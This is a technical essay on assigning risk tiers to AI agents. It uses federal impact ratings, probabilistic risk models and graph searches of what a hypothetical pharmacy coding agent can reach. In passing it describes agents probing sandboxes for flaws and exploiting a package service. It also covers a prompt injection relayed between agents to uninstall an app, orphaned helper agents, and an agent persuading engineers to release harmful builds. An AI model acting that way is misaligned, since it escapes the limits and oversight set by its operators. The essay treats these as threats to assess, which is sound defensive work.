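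The system then receives the highest rating that any of its information has for each kind of harm. In NIST's example, a power plant's control system at a military installation holds sensor data rated high for integrity and availability, and routine office data rated low for everything. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two. Its managers raise confidentiality to moderate because disclosing how the system works could do damage. Password files and cryptographic keys need protection that matches the most sensitive information on the system. It is sensible to rate an agent that can read stored credentials the same way.

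A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, reduces the three ratings to one. A system is high-impact if at least one of them is high. Under this highest-rating rule, a system takes the tier of its worst single consequence. The rule is useful because harmless functions cannot lower the rating of a system that also has a dangerous one. An agent that books meeting rooms and can shut down a power plant gets the same class as one that can only shut down the plant.

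The single rating also discards information. An agent that can only leak secrets needs different safeguards from one that can only delete files, though both may rate high. NIST notes that the US government's national security systems do not merge the ratings this way. An assessor can set an agent's tier by its highest rating and use the separate ratings to choose safeguards.

The rule is simple to apply, but agencies have often got the ratings wrong. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration told its managers that it was moving 61 air traffic systems from low or moderate to high. Many of the systems' owners appealed, but HSToday reports that 50 of the 61 ended up as high-impact. The appeals changed the result for at most 11 systems, so most of the earlier ratings had been too low. At the National Archives, the inspector general (NARA OIG) found that some owners had used incomplete forms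 and others had not used FIPS 199 at all. It said that a wrong category either wastes money on protection or leaves important operations exposed. People who must pay for the safeguards should probably not make the final decision on the rating.

### Multiplying by probability

An operator cannot determine from any of these schemes whether running a system is worth the risk, because one system in a class may fail once a week and another once a century. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a six-step method to estimate the probabilities that the schemes omit. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of a language model.

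They begin by choosing scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack, and the lists they use would give 560 combinations, which they cut down to a representative few. For each scenario they then build a model from four quantities:

Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt usually succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have worked. Suppose 20 groups make five attempts a year each, and an attempt has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. Then 2% of the 100 attempts succeed. If each success does $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $4 million a year. Where attackers have several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product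 of the chances that each fails. If two routes have a 2% and a 5% chance of success, that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%.

The third step is to estimate all these numbers for a baseline world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using historical rates and case studies. The fourth is to select indicators of what a model can do, mainly benchmarks. In the fifth, experts estimate how the numbers change with the model's ability. They answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest its model could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. If they decided that a model raised the probability of the last step in the earlier example from 10% to 30%, the expected damage would rise from $4 million to $12 million.

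Experts are unsure of their numbers, so they give a range along with a best guess. The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws one value for each quantity from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The researchers can then use the spread of results to estimate, for example, the probability that yearly damage exceeds a certain sum.

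One advantage of using numbers, as Murray and colleagues point out, is that a forecast of ten times more damage is much easier to prove false than a forecast of "significantly" more damage. Numbers also make it possible to set limits like the one in US aviation, where failures that prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The model also shows which step is the bottleneck, and so where a safeguard would help most.

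The estimates fed into the calculation are much less reliable than the calculation itself. To check the baseline, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question. Any route to harm that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, because the calculation has no term for it. The researchers also expect their method to underestimate total risk when rare events do most of the damage, and they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that spread through cascades over time.

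Those limits matter a great deal for agents. In the largest of the 2026 incidents, the agents used a route that nobody had listed, and published figures on how often test runs go wrong vary too widely to give a general rate. An operator could adapt the formula by replacing attackers and attempts with the number of runs and the chance that a run goes wrong, but would have to guess that chance. The operator would also have no baseline without AI for harm that comes from the agent's own pursuit of a goal.

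The two approaches address different questions, and an assessor can use one after the other. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004) describes how US agencies do this. They first categorise a system by the greatest harm a breach could do. They then choose safeguards based on that category, install them and test whether they work. They estimate the remaining risk only after these tests, and then decide whether the system may run. The advantage of this order for agents is that a badly wrong probability estimate cannot remove the duty to examine an agent closely, though it can still lead to a wrong decision about whether to run it.

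### Which safeguards may lower the class

An assessor can rate an agent as if it had no safeguards, or with the safeguards it has. The first rating shows how much depends on the safeguards, and the second shows what could still happen with them in place. If a company reports only the second, lower rating, readers cannot tell whether the agent is harmless or merely well guarded.

Adding safeguards can improve the average without changing the worst case. Huang and colleagues rated five open-source AI projects on how feasible various attacks were and how much harm each would do. They then rated the projects again, assuming a selected group of safeguards was at full strength and holding the harm constant. The combined score fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another. The most serious rating did not change, because the attacks behind it depended on safeguards outside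 the selected group. This was a scoring exercise that involved no real attacks, but it shows that under the highest-rating rule, a safeguard lowers the tier only if it blocks the worst consequence.

For the worst case, chemical regulators count only passive safeguards, which work without people, moving parts or power. EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* lists dikes, building enclosures and containment walls, and excludes sprinklers, valves and scrubbers. Under the eCFR text, even a dike counts only if it could withstand the event that caused the release and still work. Dam regulators are stricter still and give no credit for evacuating people, because FEMA does not want emergency procedures to substitute for a sound dam.

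The most useful requirement to carry over is that a safeguard must survive the event, because it makes the choice of which safeguards count depend on which failures are assumed. A credential that the agent never received still limits the agent, whatever it outputs. A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful actions doesn't meet the requirement, because it is part of the model that is assumed to have failed.

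| Safeguard | Honest error | Manipulation by an outsider | Agent's own harmful pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential for the system | Holds | Holds unless the attacker supplies one | Holds unless the agent finds one or gets around the check |
| Sandbox with a verified network | Holds | Holds against ordinary commands, less surely against an attacker who knows a flaw | Holds only if it can resist an agent that looks for flaws |
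| Human approval enforced by separate software | Catches errors that the person notices | Weaker, because the attacker can disguise the request | Weaker, because the agent can disguise the request |
| Trained restraint | Helps if the model recognises the danger | Uncertain, because the attacker is trying to defeat it | Gives no protection, because the assumption is that it failed |

Trained restraint prevents a great deal of harm and should count in any estimate of how often an agent will go wrong, but it should not lower a rating of what happens when the agent does go wrong. Human approval is an intermediate case. Like a scrubber at a chemical plant, it works only if it operates at the right moment, and regulators allow for scrubbers when they consider likelier accidents but not when they consider the worst case.

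As a notable exception to the preference for physical barriers, owners of chemical plants may count a written rule that keeps a tank half empty. EPA allowed this partly because such rules had proved reliable and partly to encourage more owners to adopt them. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a cap on how much it can access at once, such as one customer's record. Agents have no comparable history of reliability, so it would be safer to count the cap only where separate software enforces it.

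### Whether to credit a sandbox

The best argument for counting a sandbox is that it limits what the agent can reach. If the assessor ignores the sandbox, a hacking test in a sealed environment gets the same class as one on the open internet, and the developer gets no credit for sealing it. The EPA's reason for counting half-empty tanks also applies here, because people build more safeguards when they get credit for them.

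A sandbox holds back an agent roughly as a dam holds back a reservoir. Regulators classify a dam by what would happen if it failed, because the class determines how strong the dam must be. If a dam's strength could lower its class, the lower class would then permit a weaker dam. A developer makes the same mistake by putting an agent in a low tier because of its sandbox and then applying that tier's relaxed rules to the sandbox.

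A sandbox is also less independent of the failure it is meant to contain than a dike around leaking chlorine is, because a skilled agent may search its sandbox for weaknesses. Many sandboxes have deliberate openings, like the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited. Even for chemicals, EPA does not accept every extra layer of containment. Its *Double wall tanks and "passive mitigation"* denies credit for a tank's second wall.

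Rating the agent twice answers most of both arguments. For the rating before safeguards, the assessor treats the sandbox as having failed. That rating determines how strong the sandbox must be, who has to test it and how closely people must watch the runs. For the rating after safeguards, the assessor may give the sandbox credit if somebody has checked the actual network and the sandbox could withstand the failure that the assessor assumes. A modest sandbox could get full credit for a bookkeeping agent that might make honest errors, but it should get much less for an agent whose task is to find security flaws, because breaking out takes the same skill that is being tested.

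## Working out what an agent can reach

Once an assessor has decided what counts as one agent and which failures to assume, they can find the reachable set by searching a graph. They can do this by hand for a small company, and a computer takes less than a second for a large one. Drawing the graph is much harder, because some of the most important connections run through shells, borrowed accounts and human colleagues, and a list of the agent's permissions seldom shows them.

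### The search

The assessor starts by listing the agent's tools, the credentials it holds, the data it can read and the network connections open to it. Each system on the list becomes a node in the graph. An arrow runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can affect the second.

Each arrow has to point in the right direction. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory*, a guide from the security company behind the graph tool BloodHound, explains this with a user who belongs to a security group. The arrow runs only from the user to the group, because members gain the group's powers but the group gains no control over its members. If the group has full control of a company's network, a path leads from the user through the group to the network, although no single setting connects the user to the network.

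The search then has three steps:

1. Mark every system the agent can affect directly.
2. Follow the arrows out of each marked system and mark whatever they lead to.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new.

In symbols, let R₀ be the set of systems the agent can affect directly. Each round produces a new set:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {y : some x in Rₖ has an arrow to y}

A round can add systems but never removes any, and the number of systems is finite, so eventually Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. Rₖ is then a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule again leaves it unchanged. It is the agent's reachable set, and no arrow leads out of it.

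A program that records what it has marked processes each system and each arrow only once, so its running time grows in proportion to their total number. For a company with 10,000 systems and 200,000 arrows, that means about 210,000 steps, which is fast enough to repeat the search whenever somebody changes a permission.

An agent may need two things at once to cause an effect, such as a password and a network route to change a database. If the assessor drew one arrow from the password and another from the route, the search would count the database as reachable with either alone. The assessor can avoid this by recording a rule, "with A and B, the agent gets C", and applying every rule in each round of the search. The search still ends, because the agent never loses one thing by gaining another.

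The assessor removes an arrow if a safeguard blocks it and can withstand the assumed failure. Rating an agent both before and after safeguards therefore means running the search twice, once with every arrow and once without the removed ones.

### An online pharmacy

Suppose an online pharmacy with 200,000 customers runs a coding agent for its engineers. The agent can write to the code repository, read the company wiki and start the build service, which turns code into running software. It has no other permissions, and its machine can contact only the company's internal network.

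The build service can replace the production service, the program that runs the pharmacy's website. The production service can read and change the customer database and pay refunds from an account that the pharmacy's bank limits to $50,000 a day. Finally, an old wiki page contains a forgotten mail-system token that nobody has cancelled. Anyone with the token can send email from the pharmacy's address.

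| Round | Systems added | How the agent reaches them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code repository, build service, wiki | With its own permissions | 3 |
| 2 | Production service, mail system | By building code it has written, and by using the token in the wiki | 5 |
| 3 | Customer database, payment account | Through the production service it has changed | 7 |
| 4 | None | | 7 |

The agent's permissions cover three systems, none of which holds customer records or money, but it can reach seven systems in total.

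The agent's path to production depends on permission to both write code and start builds. If it could start builds but not write code, it could reinstall the existing program, perhaps at a bad moment, but not change what the program does. Removing either permission would close this path but make the agent much less useful to the engineers.

The pharmacy could instead require an engineer to release each build before it goes into production. If that check works, the agent can no longer reach the production service, the customer database or the payment account, which leaves four systems. Cancelling the token as well would remove the mail system and leave three. Cancelling the token alone would leave six.

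Cancelling a token is more dependable than a release check because the agent can't use a cancelled token, whatever goes wrong. A release check depends on an engineer noticing a problem in code that the agent wrote, so the assessor should ignore it when rating the agent before safeguards.

The count of seven also depends on the kind of failure the assessor assumes. A coding agent could easily damage customer records through an honest error, by writing a bug that goes into production. It is much less likely to find a stray token and send mail with it by mistake, so an assessor who assumed only honest error might leave the mail system out. *SoK* mentions an even narrower measure, which counts the resources an agent perceives as under its authority in its current working text. By that measure, the mail system would count as within the agent's reach only after the agent had opened the right wiki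 page, which is too late for the pharmacy because it wants to finish the assessment before it turns the agent on.

The wiki and the payment account each count as one system, so the assessor still has to rate the consequences separately.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions are the actions the program may perform on things it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs. The pharmacy's agent has permission to act on three systems, but it has authority over seven.

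In their example, Alice has permission to read a computer's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file without having permission. That authority comes from Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to Bob, and her behaviour in sending him copies. A graph of permissions can show the two permissions as arrows, but it cannot show Alice's behaviour.

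The cautious way for an assessor to deal with behaviour is to assume that every program and person will do anything they are able to do. Miller and Shapiro point out that this assumption gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If no path of permissions leads from the pharmacy's agent to the payroll system, the agent cannot affect payroll by any permitted route. If a path exists, the agent may or may not be able to use it.

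The other way is to account for what some programs are known to do. Miller and Shapiro argue that security researchers neglected this for decades, and so wrongly concluded that some systems could not enforce certain policies. Programmers routinely write small programs whose only purpose is to restrict what larger ones can do, and an analysis that treats every program as hostile ignores those restrictions. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions that cover both kinds of bound.

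For agents, an assessor should rely on such a program only if the agent cannot change it. The pharmacy's bank enforces the $50,000 limit on refunds, so the limit holds even if the agent rewrites the production service. If the limit were a line of code in the production service, the agent could delete it, and the assessor would have to treat the whole balance as reachable.

How a program receives its work also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The `cp` command receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. When a user copies a file with `cat`, the shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat`, which needs access only to those two files. The same choice arises with agents. An assistant that a manager asks to "summarise the Henderson contract" needs access to the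 contract archive to find it, unless the manager attaches the contract to the request.

Restrictions can also disappear as a request passes from one system to the next. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a policy that lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The company implements the policy by giving the agent a credential for sending mail, and the mail system checks only that the credential is valid. No check would stop the agent from sending a different document to Bob. When drawing the graph, an assessor should therefore use the check that the last system performs and disregard the original policy.

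Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's authority for each task as a set of effects: what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. This is much closer to what an assessor wants to know than a list of tools. They support the design with proofs under stated assumptions but have not yet measured how it works in deployment.

### The confused deputy

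An agent can gain authority by getting a more powerful program to act for it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The compiler overwrote the file, and the billing information was lost.

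The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use the company's authority to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and the company could add more.

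Hardy proposes replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise whoever holds the reference to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

An agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it has its own permissions and takes requests from people or programs that lack them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file. An employee without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might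 have exposed an attack.

A language model is easier to confuse than a compiler. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user asks one agent to read a new text message. The message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, and the first agent passes it on. The stranger who sent the message has no account on the device but can reach its settings through the two agents.

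Acting for someone who lacks a permission is often legitimate. For example, a customer who pays online has no access to the banking network, so the payment service moves the money for them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) separates legitimate requests from illegitimate ones by recording what a requester is entitled to cause, as well as what the requester may do directly. The customer is entitled to cause the payment, but Tymshare's user was not entitled to cause any change to the billing file.

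That distinction is useful for designing a system that refuses improper requests, but it affects what an agent can reach only if something enforces it. The pharmacy's agent is entitled to trigger builds, so the build service acts properly when it installs the agent's code. If that code deletes customer records, they are still lost. Unless a program checks what each requester is entitled to, an assessor should therefore draw an arrow from everyone who can send it requests to everything it will do in response.

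### When reading becomes disclosing

An agent that can read private data but has no outbound channel can disclose the data only to its own users, but adding a channel lets it send the data to anyone the channel reaches. Read permission can therefore expose private data widely, even though companies often treat it as safe because reading changes nothing.

If an agent can read r private sources and has s outbound channels, data can leave in r × s ways. With no outbound channels, no data can leave, however much the agent can read. Adding the first channel makes every source a possible leak. A manager who approves permissions one at a time will miss this. Permission to read the contract archive may be harmless when the manager grants it but become dangerous a year later, when somebody gives the agent an email account.

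With the release check in place, the pharmacy's agent can read two private sources, the repository and the wiki. While the token works, the agent can email the contents of either to anyone. After the pharmacy cancels the token, the graph has no route by which those contents can leave the company.

Without the release check, the agent can also read the customer database. It also gains a second channel, because outsiders can read whatever the production service puts on the website. Three sources and two channels make six possible leaks. Cancelling the token would cut these to three, but the agent could still publish the customer database. There may also be less obvious channels, such as the short reference text that usually accompanies a refund and that the recipient can read.

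An assessor therefore needs to treat arrows that carry data differently from arrows that carry control. The assessor can mark each arrow with what it allows (reading, changing or sending) and look for paths that start at private data and end outside the company. *AgentFlow* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent's source code. It reports a danger only if text from a prompt can influence the agent, the agent can run a sensitive tool, and the influenced text can end up in the instructions the tool receives.

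Leaks through an agent are also harder to notice. Microsoft (2026) warns that security staff can easily log direct access to a database, while data that leaves through an agent may blend in with the agent's normal work.

### Limits from access-control theory

The search assumes that the graph stays the same while the agent works, but real agents can change it by creating accounts, sharing files or granting access. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s, and their best-known result is that no method can solve it in every case.

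*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, one command might allow a file's owner to give someone else the right to read it. The paper's safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it before.

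"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every system whether a right can leak. The proof makes a table of users' access rights behave like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each user in the table stands for one square of the tape, and the rights that users have over themselves record the symbols and the state of the machine. Each move of the machine becomes a command that changes the table. A certain right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will.

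The proof assumes that commands can combine several tests and changes in any way, and that the system can create new users without limit, because the tape has to be able to grow. If nothing new can be created, an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take impractically long on large tables. If each command makes only one change, a reasonably fast algorithm exists for any given system, but Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, one of them in a proof about these one-change systems, and reported them in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

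Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out deciding safety for a particular system, or even for whole classes of systems. Readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever prove a system safe, which Miller and Shapiro call a misunderstanding.

The take-grant model is such a class. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains that researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result. The model represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, and only four rules can change the graph:

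- Take: a party with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has.
- Grant: a party with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own.
- Create: a party can make a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: a party can delete rights it has over another.

If these are the only rules, an algorithm can decide whether one party could ever obtain a given right over another. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, like that of the simple search, even though the parties can create any number of new nodes.

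Even under four rules, rights can move in unexpected ways. In one of Snyder's examples, party A can grant rights to C but cannot take any from C. A creates a new node and gives C the right to grant rights to that node. C then grants one of its own rights to the node, and A takes that right from it. The node works like a shared folder in which a colleague leaves a password. A search that starts from an agent and follows arrows forward can also miss rights the agent could gain. If a colleague can grant rights to the agent, the arrow points from the colleague to the agent, so the search will not find the colleague, who could give the agent every right they hold.

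The basic test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which the original owners never hand over the right, although someone may trick them into helping in other ways. Another method finds the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to change hands, which Snyder calls the conspiracy. For an agent, that number shows how many other people or programs would have to go along with it.

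Neither model fits an agent exactly. A company's access rules are usually few and fixed, which makes them more like take-grant than the general case. But an agent that can write and install software can create new rules, such as a program that gives out access under conditions the agent chose. The theorem of 1976 rules out a method that is exactly right for every system, but an assessor can still use one that overestimates what the agent can reach. If the assessor treats every system the agent can change as fully under its control, and adds an arrow for everyone who could give the agent new rights, the simple search still finishes quickly. A "no" from this search is reliable, but more of the results will be "maybe".

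All of these methods rely on the rules working as written, so none would have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's package service.

### Connections that are hard to draw

A shell is a single entry in a list of tools, but it can do the work of many others. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list every tool available to it in one session and sort the tools' effects into ten classes. The agent listed 143 tools, and the shell by itself could produce five of the ten classes of effect: writing files, starting programs, using the network, changing the code repository and reading stored secrets.

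Takashita then worked out whether each effect would still be possible if someone blocked every tool for it except the shell. The same five effects would be. The other five, which included messaging people and publishing things, required credentials that the shell didn't have. The classification covered one session, relied on the agent's own reading of the tool descriptions, and ignored any approval prompts. Still, the reason for the result applies to shells in general. An assessor should draw an arrow from a shell to everything its machine and accounts can contact, and remove arrows only where a credential or network route is missing.

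A browser raises the same difficulty on other people's systems. The agent can use any account the browser is logged in to, so each of those accounts needs its own node listing everything the account's owner can do there. The rest of the web has to be a single node because nobody can list every site, but the assessor can add separate nodes for sensitive sites such as the police tip line.

The lack of a credential is also weaker protection online than it seems. Many companies now offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live, publicly reachable MCP servers, which found that 40.55% exposed tools without checking who was asking. An agent with an open internet connection can try those tools without a password.

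When an agent runs under an employee's account, the assessor has to include everything the employee can do, even if the agent's only job is to book meetings. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. It also warns about systems that check permissions only when the agent starts. If a manager withdraws a permission at noon, an agent that started in the morning may still be using it, and a graph drawn from the current settings will not show that access.

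Other agents are nodes like any other system, with arrows to whatever they can affect. Their permissions are often broader than the job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that hands a summarising task to a helper. The helper should not inherit permission to write, but many systems do not narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another. One remedy is a credential that its holder can restrict before passing it on, for example by adding a time limit or a single permitted recipient. An assessor can then record narrower access on the arrow, provided that the receiving system interprets and checks the restrictions.

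Shutting down an agent doesn't always end its reach, because helpers it started can keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes these orphaned agents. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) examines how a tool request from an agent connected to several MCP servers can run on a different server from the intended one. The assessor may therefore know that the agent calls a tool named "send invoice" but not which company's software will handle the request.

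People are the hardest part of the graph to draw. In Takashita's session, 11 of the 143 tools could reach a person, and people have credentials that the agent lacks. If the assessor draws an arrow from the agent to every employee it can message, and from each employee to everything that employee can do, the reachable set soon includes the whole company. But without people, the graph omits the influence an agent can have by writing persuasive messages to the finance department.

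Snyder's idea of counting conspirators offers a way between these extremes. The assessor can report what the agent reaches with nobody's help, what it reaches if one person does as it asks, and what it reaches if two do. With a release check, the pharmacy's agent reaches four systems on its own and all seven if it persuades one engineer to release a harmful build. From both numbers, the pharmacy can see that the safety of its customer database depends on one person's attention. If each release needed approval from two engineers, the agent would have to persuade both, though the second may simply trust the first.

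### What identity-graph tools show and miss

Security teams already use software that draws graphs of who can access what. BloodHound is one such tool, and in July 2026 its makers extended it to cover agents built on Microsoft's platforms. The main difficulty, Shamir (2026) explains in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, is that an agent often acts under a different identity from the person using it.

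An employee with few permissions can reach sensitive resources through an agent that uses its maker's credentials, as in the earlier example of patient records. Shamir points out that each setting may look reasonable on its own, since the employee is allowed to use the agent and the maker needs the access. BloodHound draws an arrow from the agent to the identity it acts as, then follows the arrows from that identity.

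If an agent uses its maker's credentials and requires no login, anyone with the link can reach whatever the maker can. Another Microsoft guide (2026) lists missing authentication and sharing an agent across an entire organisation among common configuration mistakes. Anyone who can edit the agent has even more power, because they can change its instructions while it keeps using the maker's credentials.

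Graphs can also show how many agents depend on one credential. Microsoft's identity system lets a developer create many agent identities from one template, called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that all of them authenticate with the blueprint's credential. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each customer organisation. If four organisations use it, a thief who obtains the credential could act as up to 1,000 agents. Some permissions belong to the blueprint and don't appear on the individual agents, so an assessor who inspects only an agent's own entry will miss them.

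BloodHound leaves out any connection that it cannot confirm. When Shamir wrote, it did not yet show who shares connections with whom or who may run certain automated workflows, and on Microsoft's Foundry platform it did not yet cover the agents themselves or the links between them. Shamir defends these omissions by arguing that a graph is useful only if its arrows are real. That is sensible for security staff, who would waste time on false paths, but in classifying an agent it causes the more dangerous kind of error, which is underestimating what the agent can reach. When BloodHound shows a path, the assessor can be fairly sure that it exists, but a path may also exist when BloodHound shows none. To rule out a path reliably, an assessor has to add the unconfirmed connections by hand.

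BloodHound's collector also does not read credentials or stored secrets. This makes it safer to run, but it would probably miss the token in the pharmacy's wiki, which is ordinary text on a page. The pharmacy would need to search its documents separately for passwords and tokens and add what it found to the graph.

An inventory tool lists only the agents it can find. Microsoft Defender's inventory includes agents registered with Microsoft's management service, agents on supported outside platforms and agents that Defender discovers on employees' computers. It may not include an agent that a team runs on an unsupported platform.

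Other tools build the graph from an agent's source code, which can show connections that exist only inside a program. *AgentLens* (2026) looks for paths that start where outsiders can send input and end at an operation that could do damage, and accounts for any guardrails along the way. This suits assessments that assume an outsider manipulates the agent. If the agent makes an honest mistake or pursues harm on its own, the path can start at the agent, so the assessor should not discard a dangerous operation just because outsiders cannot trigger it.

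Takashita compared two ways of checking that an AI component in a trading application cannot place orders. The existing check searched one file for forbidden names, but its list omitted the functions that placed orders and included `place_order`, a name that appeared nowhere in the code. Takashita replaced it with a check that traces which functions call which others, then planted eight security holes. The new check found all eight, while the old one found two.

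Takashita wrote both the application and the check, so this was a favourable test. On a second program, a note-taking application, the check at first reported that three functions could reach a dangerous operation. The true number was 11. The check undercounted because the program made some calls in a form that it had not encountered before and did not follow.

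## Rating the consequences and assigning a tier

The pharmacy's coding agent can reach seven systems. To judge how much harm it could do there, an assessor has to list its possible effects on those systems, rate each effect, and combine the ratings into a tier. This takes much more judgement than finding the systems did. Published schemes combine ratings in different ways, so they can put the same agent in different tiers.

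### What to rate

Severity is how bad an effect is for whoever suffers it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing attacks on agents, uses three grades. Severity is low if losses are limited and recovery is straightforward, moderate if recovery takes effort and extra resources, and high if the effect causes major disruption or loss and recovery is slow or impossible.

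The number of people affected needs its own rating. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls this blast radius and gives one point for a single user, two for a team or department, and three for a whole enterprise or the public. Three is the maximum, so a shop with 500 customers and a bank with 50 million can both get a three. An assessor should also write down the actual number.

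Reversibility is whether someone can undo an effect, how fast, and at what cost. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve classes of action, treats opening a pull request (proposing a change to a program's code) as reversible and deploying code to production as irreversible. The pharmacy's agent can get from opening a pull request to deploying code in two steps, so an assessor has to rate the effect at the end of a path as well as the tool at its start.

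Fixed lists like these don't account for the agent's environment. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, instead treats an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. By that test, deleting a file is reversible only where the system keeps old versions. Even a perfect restoration may come too late, for example if a pharmacy has already shipped medicine based on a wrong record.

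Irreversible actions seem to be rare in practice. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and judged about 8,000 of them (0.8%) irreversible. These figures cover only the actions agents took. An assessor needs to know which actions an agent could take, because an agent that has only ever read a database may still have permission to delete it.

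Speed matters in relation to detection. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. If the damage accumulates at a steady rate, then

Total damage = damage per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Halving the time to detection therefore does as much good as halving the rate, but only for harm that builds up gradually. If an agent can copy a whole database in five minutes, it makes little difference whether somebody notices after an hour or a week.

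Finally, the assessor notes whether the harm falls on outsiders. Outsiders did not choose to run the agent and usually cannot restrict it, and the company has less reason to prevent their losses than its own. Van hamme and colleagues have assessors ask about "business impact", so harm to customers counts only to the extent that it also hurts the company, such as through a fine. An assessor who uses their grades should also use them to rate the harm to the people affected.

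### Rating the pharmacy's agent

To rate the pharmacy's agent, suppose that the finance team reviews refunds once a week, that the mail system can send 100 messages a second, and that the agent cannot reach the nightly backups of the customer database. These are the ratings before safeguards:

| Effect | Severity | People affected | Reversibility | Speed against detection | Who bears the harm | Rating |
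|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose customer records | Reveals illnesses and medicines | Up to 200,000 | None | Minutes to copy, perhaps weeks to notice | Customers | High |
| Change customer records | A wrong medicine or dose could kill | Anyone whose order ships before staff find the error | Backups restore the record but not the patient's health | Small changes may go unnoticed for days | Customers | High |
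| Pay false refunds | Up to $50,000 a day | The pharmacy's owners and staff | Partial, if recipients return the money | Up to a week, so up to $350,000 | The pharmacy | Moderate |
| Send email in the pharmacy's name | False medical advice, or requests for card details | Up to 200,000 | None, though a correction can follow | About 33 minutes to email every customer | Customers | High |

The refund rating assumes the pharmacy could survive losing $350,000. If it couldn't, the rating would be high. A daily review of refunds would cut the maximum loss to about $50,000, but it wouldn't limit the other effects.

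Under the highest-rating rule, which US agencies use for their own computers, the agent belongs in the high tier. Safeguards change the result only in some combinations:

| Safeguards that work | Worst remaining effect | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Disclosed or altered customer records | High |
| Cancelled mail token | Disclosed or altered customer records | High |
| Engineer's check before each release | Leaked source code, or forged email to the few people whose addresses the agent can find | Moderate |
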